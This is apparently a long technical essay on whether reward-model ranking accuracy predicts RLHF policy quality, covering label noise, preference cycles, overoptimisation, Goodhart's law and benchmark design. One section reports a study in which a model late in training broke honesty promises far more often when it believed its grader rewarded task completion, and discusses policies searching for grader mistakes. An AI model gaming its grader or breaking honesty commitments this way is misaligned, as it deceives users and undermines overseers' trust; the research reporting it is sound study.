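A defender of the Llama 2 claim can reply that random errors average out. If raters choose the better answer 70% of the time, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on enough similar pairs will still give that answer the higher score. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting 25% of the training labels lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench only from 84.3% to 80.4%. Training on entirely random labels lowered it to 53.2%, close to chance.

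The reply also applies to testing. Under the formula above, a reward model that matches the majority more often always has higher expected accuracy. Two models that match it in 80% and 85% of pairs should score 62% and 64%. With 1,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the better model could easily come second. With 100,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.15 points, and the better model is practically certain to score higher. The 70% limit still applies, but it does not matter for choosing between the two models.

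All this assumes that raters' errors are independent of the answers' content. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which follows a pattern that a model can learn. If most raters mistake a confident tone for correctness, collecting more votes makes the wrong label more certain. A reward model would then become more accurate on these labels by learning to reward a confident tone.

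Averaging preference labels keeps the majority's taste and drops the rest. Suppose 60% of users value a brief answer 1 point more than a detailed one, and 40% value the detailed answer 3 points more. Choosing the brief answer adds an average of 0.6 points per user, and choosing the detailed one adds 1.2. A reward model that perfectly predicts the majority's preference would pick the brief answer, even though the detailed one does more good overall.

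For an underspecified prompt, the majority vote tends to favour the more common interpretation, while the best response may be to ask what the user meant. Automatic evaluation can hide this problem. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark with a language model as judge. In the six cases where a chatbot asked for clarification, its response lost five times. A reward model that penalises such questions could therefore be accurate, and a chatbot trained with it could score well on WildBench, without serving users better.

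Equally good answers are less of a problem in training than in testing, because evenly split votes train the reward model to give them similar scores. But a majority label turns a three-to-two vote into a win, and an ordinary accuracy test then counts the opposite ranking as a mistake. RewardBench 2 has a separate Ties test for prompts with several equally correct answers.

### When majority preference is circular

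A single score per answer can fail even if every rater is consistent and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a question has a brief answer, a detailed one and a humorous one, and the users fall into three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Humorous |
| 2 | Detailed | Humorous | Brief |
| 3 | Humorous | Brief | Detailed |

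Groups 1 and 3 prefer brief answers to detailed ones, groups 1 and 2 prefer detailed to humorous, and groups 2 and 3 prefer humorous to brief, so each preference has a two-thirds majority. Any strict ranking therefore contradicts the majority on at least one of the three pairs. The best ranking matches (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or 56%, of individual votes. A model that compared answers in pairs, instead of scoring each one separately, could match 67%.

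If the dataset covers all three pairs equally, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the three scores are equal. If it has no comparisons between brief and humorous responses, the best fit scores brief responses 0.69 above detailed ones and detailed responses 0.69 above humorous ones. The reward model then predicts that 80% of users prefer brief to humorous responses, although only a third do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar example to show that the policy RLHF produces can depend on which comparisons the developers collected.

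*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, assuming no exact ties, scores can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. How often cycles occur is harder to say. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the proportions of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, if people's rankings are random or depend only on quality differences that stay within fixed bounds.

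That theorem rules out a perfect reward model under these assumptions, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy or chatbot quality is lost in practice. The loss could be small. One cycle among hundreds of mediocre answers would be enough for the theorem to hold, but it would hardly matter if a clear majority preferred some other answer to all of them. Cycles can also form among near ties, where every majority is tiny.

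### The SEAL audit

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) examined what a reward model had learned from Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a well-known dataset of 160,800 human-labeled pairs meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. The study used two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both had been trained on three other datasets, but only one had also been trained on hh-rlhf.

GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer for 19 features. Two were the intended values, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's score. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the model trained without hh-rlhf and raised it by 2.09 in the model trained with it. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. On average, training on hh-rlhf moved the scores in the intended direction.

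To measure what they call alignment resistance, Revel and colleagues counted the pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected. This came to 26% for the model trained on hh-rlhf:

| Order of the two scores | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both models | 48% | 86% |
| Right only after training on hh-rlhf | 26% | 74% |
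| Wrong in both models | 18% | 34% |
| Wrong only after training on hh-rlhf | 8% | 47% |

The 26% is the sum of the last two rows and covers the whole dataset, though the abstract is worded as if it applied only where the language model disagreed with the human labels. The 26% is also an error rate on the reward model's own training data, so the model's error rate on new pairs could well be higher.

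Some of these failures may come from wrong labels. When both reward models disagreed with the human label on a pair, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. The human may have chosen the worse answer in these cases, and a reward model that scored higher by agreeing with that choice would have been a worse guide. But language models can share a bias from similar training text, so their agreement is not independent proof that the label is wrong.

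Ambiguous pairs probably account for another part. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, the reward model often gave both answers similar scores, and the researchers read the pairs and confirmed that many were hard to tell apart. When scores are that close, a slight change in either one can reverse the ranking. The 73% may overstate the problem, since each feature was marked only yes or no, and two helpful answers would count as equal even if one were much better. The preprint, *SEAL* (2024), also includes a pair that is ambiguous for another reason, because it is unclear what a chatbot should learn from a preference for either answer. A user asks about shooting a Chinese flag. One answer begins with "Sure" and then advises finding another form of expression, and the other tells the user to stop asking about the United States government.

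### Reward models that represent disagreement

Developers can train on the raters' votes instead of reducing them to one label. If three of four raters prefer an answer, a Bradley–Terry model trained on the vote share has its lowest loss when σ(gap) = 0.75, where the gap is the difference between the two answers' reward scores. That is a gap of about 1.1. With a majority label, the target is 1, and training keeps widening the gap as if all four raters had agreed.

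Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score one answer well above the other even when raters disagree about which is better. One model, trained to predict average HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual vote made the gaps smaller overall but did not help identify the pairs on which raters disagreed.

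They then trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. Its ranking accuracy on MultiPref was 66.4%, against 66.3% for a standard model trained on majority labels. They also measured how often each model rated a random pair that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on. The new model did so 61.5% of the time and the standard one 45.8%, slightly below chance, a difference that didn't show up in their ranking accuracies.

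Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with several reward models, aiming for the share of models that prefer an answer to match the share of people who do. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a single model can only choose one side, and choosing the majority's gives a squared error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Three models split two to one in favor of that answer give an error of about 0.001. In tests on four datasets, ensembles of two to four models often matched the votes better than any single ranking could. This comparison somewhat understates what a single model can do, since a Bradley–Terry model can also express a 70% preference through the size of the gap between its scores for the two answers.

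In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two Bradley–Terry models built from MultiPref, one trained on vote shares and one on majority labels, and also used them to train a policy. The majority-label model was more accurate on RewardBench (75.9% to 71.7%) but less accurate on PPE-P, another preference benchmark (57.1% to 59.3%). With a larger reward model as the simulated judge, the two did about equally well in best-of-N. In PPO, answers from the policy trained with the majority-label model soon got worse, while the vote-share model did not show the same rapid decline. The model with higher RewardBench accuracy was therefore the worse choice for PPO, at least in this small experiment with a one-billion-parameter policy.

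Predicting a variance was not enough by itself. In the model that Fang and colleagues studied, each answer has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and

P(y₁ beats y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every r and s by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so votes alone can't fix the scale of the uncertainty. The basic version of this model also declined quickly in PPO. The team's remedy was to add rough labels showing whether each answer was above a low and a high quality threshold. That gave stable PPO training and better best-of-N results, but the labels came from a strong reward model or a language-model judge, so the gain may owe as much to the extra information as to the treatment of disagreement.

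### Pairs whose right answer depends on the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) is a benchmark in which the right answer depends on who is asking. Each of its 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society comes from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that followed the list and a "rejected" answer that deliberately avoided it. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave the chosen answers 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected answers 1.4 to 1.5. Both kinds scored well for factual accuracy, but the rejected answers scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness.

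Reward models given only the question and the answers did better than chance. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72% to 76% depending on the subject, perhaps because many personal wishes overlap with ordinary good advice. When Ma and colleagues also gave it the user's list, its accuracy rose to 98% to 99%. Most of these pairs therefore have a right answer, but the prompt alone isn't enough to identify it. A user's past questions could in principle supply the missing information, but simply adding them to the input made standard reward models less accurate.

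Ma and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of generated answers. They used six reward models to select the best of 16 answers from a small Qwen model and to train that model with PPO. A larger Qwen model scored the answers against each user's list. Before PPO training, the small model averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Mean accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
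|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best results with both methods, but the least accurate came a close second. PPO with two of the other reward models made the policy worse, perhaps partly because Ma and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero.

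On Ma and colleagues' personalised benchmark, accuracy had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. This measure is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when they are reversed. The correlations were lower for two earlier personalised benchmarks, at 0.09 and 0.03 for Chatbot Arena-Personalized and 0.09 and 0.14 for PRISM-Personalized. Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor, and put more weight on measures that emphasise the top of the ranking, on which it did much better.

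Six reward models are too few to support that description. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B would raise the correlations from 0.26 to 0.70 and from 0.37 to 0.90. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, but it doesn't show whether a seventh reward model would follow the same pattern.

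## Experiments with a simulated judge: how ranking errors grow under optimisation

When raters disagree, it is hard to tell whether a reward model has misjudged an answer or the label is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the raters with a second reward model. Its scores are the ground truth by definition, so every preference pair has a correct label. It can also score millions of generated answers, which would be far too expensive with human raters.

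### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. Their simulated judge was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. A policy generated two answers to each prompt, and the judge's higher-scoring answer was labelled as preferred. The team trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models and had the judge score the results. The small model's score is the proxy reward, and the judge's score is the ground truth reward.

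The judge is usually much larger than the reward models that imitate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says this difference in size mimics real projects, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

The simulation measures only the gap between a reward model and its labels. It leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, which appears when, for example, labellers choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so it may be easier to train a small one to match a large one than to match people. For both reasons, the simulation may make reward models look safer to optimise against than they are.

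One example shows how much the judge can differ from a person. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers, and the judge scored it 0.48. Out of 30,000 answers, the reward model picked an explanation of how potholes let water in. The judge scored that 0.55, so the simulation counts it as the better answer.

### True quality rises, then falls

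Gao and colleagues measured how the simulated judge's average score changed as they optimised harder against a small reward model. At first, the judge's score and the small model's score both rose. Later, the small model's score kept rising while the judge's fell, which is called overoptimisation.

They plotted the judge's score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. If R is the increase in the judge's average score, these curves fitted the results well:

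Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast true quality rises with distance, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. Both must be estimated separately for each method. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who tracks only the proxy reward would see neither the peak nor the return to zero.

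Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for all sizes, but β fell as the reward model grew, so training could go further before quality declined. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, while training once on 8,000 different ones did.

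These results favour the Llama 2 claim, since larger reward models and more data also raised ranking accuracy in Meta's project. Gao and colleagues tested a related idea, that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. They found weak evidence for it in best-of-1,000. Loss also depends on the gaps between scores, so it captures somewhat more than accuracy does.

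Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-N did for the same gain, so a given divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the original policy but did not change the judge's score at that distance, so its effect was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

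The formula also suggests why regular data collection helped Llama 2. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gain is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds about 0.69βd. This can't continue indefinitely because the formula breaks down at very short distances. The team also did not test the formula with repeated rounds.

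### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues explain the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways in which optimising a measure can make it diverge from its intended goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. The highest-scoring answer is likely to be good but also to have an error in its favour, so its true quality is usually lower than its score suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer helps. Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure.

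Gao and colleagues think that regressional Goodhart explains why true quality rises more slowly than the proxy reward from the start, and that extremal Goodhart mainly causes the later decline in true quality. They expected no adversarial effects because their policies were too weak.

### When accuracy is a direct lever

If random error is the only problem, and it follows a normal distribution, we can calculate how much a given ranking accuracy is worth.

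Let the quality q of a policy's answers to a prompt be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is r = q + z, where the error z is independent of q and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The correlation between score and quality is then ρ = 1/√(1 + σ²).

Now draw two answers. Let u be the difference in their quality, rescaled to have standard deviation 1. The difference in their scores, rescaled in the same way, is ρu + √(1 − ρ²)w, where w is another standard normal variable, independent of u. The point (u, w) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, which happens for directions that cover an angle of π + 2 arcsin ρ out of the full 2π. The ranking accuracy a is therefore

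a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or equivalently ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2)).

An accuracy of 50% gives ρ = 0, 75% gives 0.71, and 100% gives 1.

The last step is to find the gain from best-of-N. An answer whose score is s standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality of ρs. If e_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, best-of-N therefore raises average quality by ρ·e_N. This maximum grows slowly. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it as (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 1.77 for N = 16. The gains, in standard deviations of quality, are:

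| Ranking accuracy | ρ | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Under these assumptions, the Llama 2 claim is true for best-of-N, because the more accurate reward model gives better answers for every N above 1. The benefit shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. With 16 answers, raising accuracy from 65% to 75% improves the chosen answer by 0.45 standard deviations, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.09. Accuracy here means agreement with true quality, so a figure based on noisy human labels, such as Llama 2's 63.2%, would understate it.

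A similar result holds for the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the scores are normally distributed, this shifts the distribution upwards without changing its shape. A shift of t standard deviations produces a KL divergence of t²/2 from the starting policy and raises quality by ρt, so the gain is ρ√(2·KL). Accuracy again determines the gain at a given KL divergence, but the divergence reached under a given penalty also depends on the reward variance.

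In this model, true quality never falls, however strong the optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so their reward models must have made errors of a kind this model leaves out.

### Rare but large errors

A reward model could score 95% of answers correctly and give the other 5% enormous scores unrelated to their quality. It would rank a pair correctly whenever neither answer had an inflated score, and half the time otherwise, so its ranking accuracy would be (1 + 0.95²)/2, or 95.1%.

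In best-of-N, it picks the best answer if none of the N has an inflated score. Otherwise it picks an answer that is only average. The gain is therefore 0.95^N · e_N, which can be compared with the gains from reward models whose errors are normal:

| Reward model | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.1% accurate, normal errors | 1.02 | 1.75 | 2.48 |
| 95.1% accurate, rare large errors | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
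| 65% accurate, normal errors | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.14 |

The first two reward models have the same accuracy, but at N = 100 one is nearly perfect and the other is useless. By N = 16, the one with rare large errors is already slightly worse than a reward model with only 65% accuracy. This is the same effect as in the earlier example with 16 answers.

In this simulation, answers received inflated scores at random. If some kind of bad answer, such as confident falsehoods, received them more often, heavy optimisation would leave the policy worse than it started. Adding pairs to the accuracy test would not distinguish the first two reward models, because both would still score 95.1%. A developer would have to look at the size of the errors or at the answers that score highest.

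A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that, with such errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and performing no better than it does.

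Suppose one answer in 100 million gets a score 10,000 points too high. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by 10 points. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.01, since it behaves as before 99.9% of the time.

If errors have light tails and are independent of quality, however, Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided quality itself has a light tail and no upper bound. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two public reward models on random text, and one of them also on 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that 1% of the time produced the highest-scoring sequence they found would gain only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

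This is fairly reassuring about extreme glitches, but not about systematic errors. Kwa and colleagues note that the independence assumption seems false in practice. If a reward model overrates long or flattering answers, its errors depend on the answer's content, and a policy can learn to produce that content.

The same problem appears when developers measure the average size of errors instead of ranking accuracy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a reward model can have a small training error and still lead to a policy with high regret, which is the shortfall in true quality compared with the best policy available. This can happen because training error is averaged over one set of answers, and the policy may give different answers after optimisation, which are the ones that determine regret.

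In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound the size of this effect for best-of-N. Selecting the best of N answers can make any answer up to N times as probable as before, so rare errors can become up to N times as common. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of quality is at most of the order of √(N·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the policy's own answers. They also prove that the loss grows at about this rate in some cases.

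For example, a reward model that scores 99% of answers correctly and the rest one point too high has a mean squared error of only 0.01. A single answer has a 1% chance of being scored wrongly, but the chance of at least one error among 100 answers is 63%. In practice, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N with a public reward model at first gave more correct answers to the GSM8K mathematics questions as N grew, then fewer. They propose a more cautious way of choosing among the answers, which has a guaranteed minimum performance however many answers one samples.

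### Ten reward models trained on flipped labels

The calculations so far show that accuracy could be a very good guide or a very bad one. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used simulated judges to measure how good a guide it is for real neural networks.

The researchers started with about 112,000 public preference pairs and made ten versions of the training data by flipping different shares of the labels. They then trained one reward model on each version, starting each from the same Llama 3 chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Each reward model was the judge once, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured each proxy's accuracy by how often it agreed with the judge on pairs from RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2.

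They also used all ten reward models to improve the same Llama 3 chatbot, by choosing the best of 1,280 answers and by training with PPO without a KL penalty. To compare the outcomes, they defined the normalised drop ratio:

(J(π) − J(π₀))/(J(π*) − J(π₀)).

Here J is the judge's average score, π₀ the original policy, π the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* a policy optimised against the judge itself with the same settings. If optimising against the judge raises the average score from 0 to 2, but optimising against the proxy raises it only to 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 0 means no improvement, and a negative ratio means optimising against the proxy made the policy worse.

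More accurate proxies generally gave better policies:

| Correlation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Kendall's coefficient is the share of comparisons in which two rankings agree minus the share in which they disagree. A value of 0.66 therefore means that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time, and 0.47 means about 73%. Both are well above the 50% expected by chance, but at 0.47 a developer who always chose the more accurate reward model for PPO would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Most of these mistakes probably involve reward models of similar accuracy, which Wen and colleagues found could lead to quite different outcomes.

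Because the ten reward models differed only in their share of flipped labels, accuracy was more likely to predict the outcome than it would have been among reward models with different architectures and training data. In a further best-of-N test, the correlation was markedly lower for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data may have been too similar to tell apart. They also compared public reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with their best-of-32 results on MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4o. The relationship was again positive, with considerable scatter.

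### Which test pairs predict the outcome

Wen and colleagues then changed the accuracy test to see what would make it a better predictor. When they tested the reward model on answers from the policy it would train, a Llama 3 model, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. Matching the test pairs to the policy's own answers may therefore matter less than it seems, at least when the policy starts from a model much like those that wrote the test answers.

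The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs contrasted a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to the strength of the optimisation. PPO moves the policy towards answers that the judge ranks highly, so the reward model has to rank good answers correctly against each other. This finding is in some tension with the Llama 2 team's view that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most, although Wen and colleagues sorted answers by rank rather than by how obvious the difference was.

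The correlation also depended on the subject of the prompts. For best-of-N, accuracy on coding prompts correlated at 0.72 with results on coding prompts, but only at 0.24 with results on mathematics prompts. This pattern disappeared under PPO, where accuracy on mathematics prompts hardly predicted results on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.15. PPO changes one set of parameters for all prompts, so training on one subject can affect the others. When GPT-4o reworded a growing share of the test prompts without changing their meaning, the correlation for PPO fell steadily, while best-of-N was less affected.

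Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the variation between randomly drawn test sets of pairs, which was 0.04 to 0.05. Other ranking measures did about as well as accuracy. Calibration error, which compares the reward model's predicted probabilities with how often it is right, did far worse, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

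For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though less so in large test sets. The advantage is smaller when the number of human comparisons is fixed instead, since sorting five answers takes several comparisons. In a simulation with noisy raters, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N, although the returns diminished quickly on a small budget. They made no significant difference for PPO.

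A moderate KL penalty made PPO's results easier to predict from accuracy. The Spearman correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.1. This fits the idea that accuracy is more informative when optimisation is mild. But the main experiment, also without a penalty, gave 0.61 rather than 0.48, so the correlation for PPO is evidently not very stable.

### Whether random error explains the results

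Wen and colleagues also compared their results with the normal-error model, looking at what share of the increase in the reward model's score is a real increase in quality. If errors are normal and independent, this share is ρ², which is about a fifth at 65% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine-tenths at 90%. They calculated the relationship numerically, but the sine formula above gives exactly the same curve.

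Some of the best-of-N results fell far from this curve. When the judge was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, true quality hardly declined as N grew, as the normal-error model predicts. When the judge was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, quality eventually fell for nearly all proxies, including some that were about as accurate as proxies in the first group. The proxies must therefore have made different kinds of errors, which their accuracy figures did not show.

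The second judge is an odd stand-in for people because it was trained partly on deliberately wrong labels. Its preferences may be erratic in ways that are unusually hard to imitate. Still, the comparison shows that trained reward models can be equally accurate but lead to unequal results, as the mathematics allows.

### Testing reward models by how they are overoptimised

Mathematics problems offer a way to study overoptimisation without a simulated judge, because the ground truth is whether the final answer is correct. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used this to test 14 public reward models. For each one, they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to results with up to 1,024 answers per problem. They then defined the degree of overoptimisation as

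γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of the KL divergence, f is the curve for the true reward and g is the curve for the reward model. A γ of 0 means that the two curves coincide.

This measure predicted how well the reward models worked in best-of-64 and in PPO, with r² above 0.7 for PPO. An r² of 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a straight line. The strong result for best-of-64 on the same problems is partly due to how γ is calculated, since it uses answers that the reward model selected. The results for PPO and for a separate set of Chinese exam questions are more informative.

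Calculating γ takes over 500,000 answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would predict it. They compared 16 designs, including these, using two different policies:

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | r² with γ, MetaMATH policy | r² with γ, Llama 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 version without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
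| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones averaged 407 and explained every step. A reward model could do well by recognising style or length, without checking the mathematics. In the last two rows, a reward model got credit only if it scored every correct answer above every wrong one, so it could fail because of one wrong answer with an inflated score. This may be why these designs came so close to γ.

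Averaging over all pairs of correct and wrong answers predicted γ less well than the strict rule did, but often predicted PPO results better. The design that best predicted PPO results had an r² above 0.83 with them, while one with an r² close to 0.9 with γ had an r² of only 0.74 with PPO results. Kim and colleagues interpret this as another example of Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark solely to match γ. With only 14 reward models, differences of this size may also be partly due to chance.

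In mathematics, the weak correlations that others have found for accuracy were due in large part to the choice of test pairs. The Llama 2 claim is much better supported if "accuracy" means accuracy on varied answers that differ in correctness but not in style. Kim and colleagues found a similar improvement for code in best-of-16, but the results for safety were less clear.

### Policies that take their grader into account

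Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart from the models of 2022, but newer models can reason about how they are graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of the model from each stage on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second copy's documents, these were swapped.

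They then gave both copies tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected its behaviour much more late in training than early on. Early in training, the model broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%.

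The experiment did not vary a reward model's accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about the Llama 2 claim, but it does point to a limit of accuracy tests. The answers in a fixed set of preference pairs come from models that were not optimising for the score of the reward model under test. A policy that can infer what its grader rewards could deliberately search for the grader's mistakes. The grader's error rate on ordinary pairs, even if very small, would not show how many such mistakes the policy could find.

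## Three experiments in which the more accurate reward model did not win

With simulated judges, more accurate reward models usually produce better policies, but there are many exceptions. Three papers from 2023 and 2024 each reported a case where a less accurate reward model produced an equally good or better policy.

### Reward models trained on AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could replace the people who label preference pairs. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels that PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, gave to the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 XS policy with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, and asked people to judge the answers.

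| Task | Accuracy, human-label reward model | Accuracy, AI-label reward model | Result, human-label policy | Result, AI-label policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

Accuracy here means agreement with held-out human labels. The results for summaries and helpful dialogue are win rates against the starting policy. For harmless dialogue, they are the share of answers that raters considered harmless, which was 64% before training. In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-label policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue.

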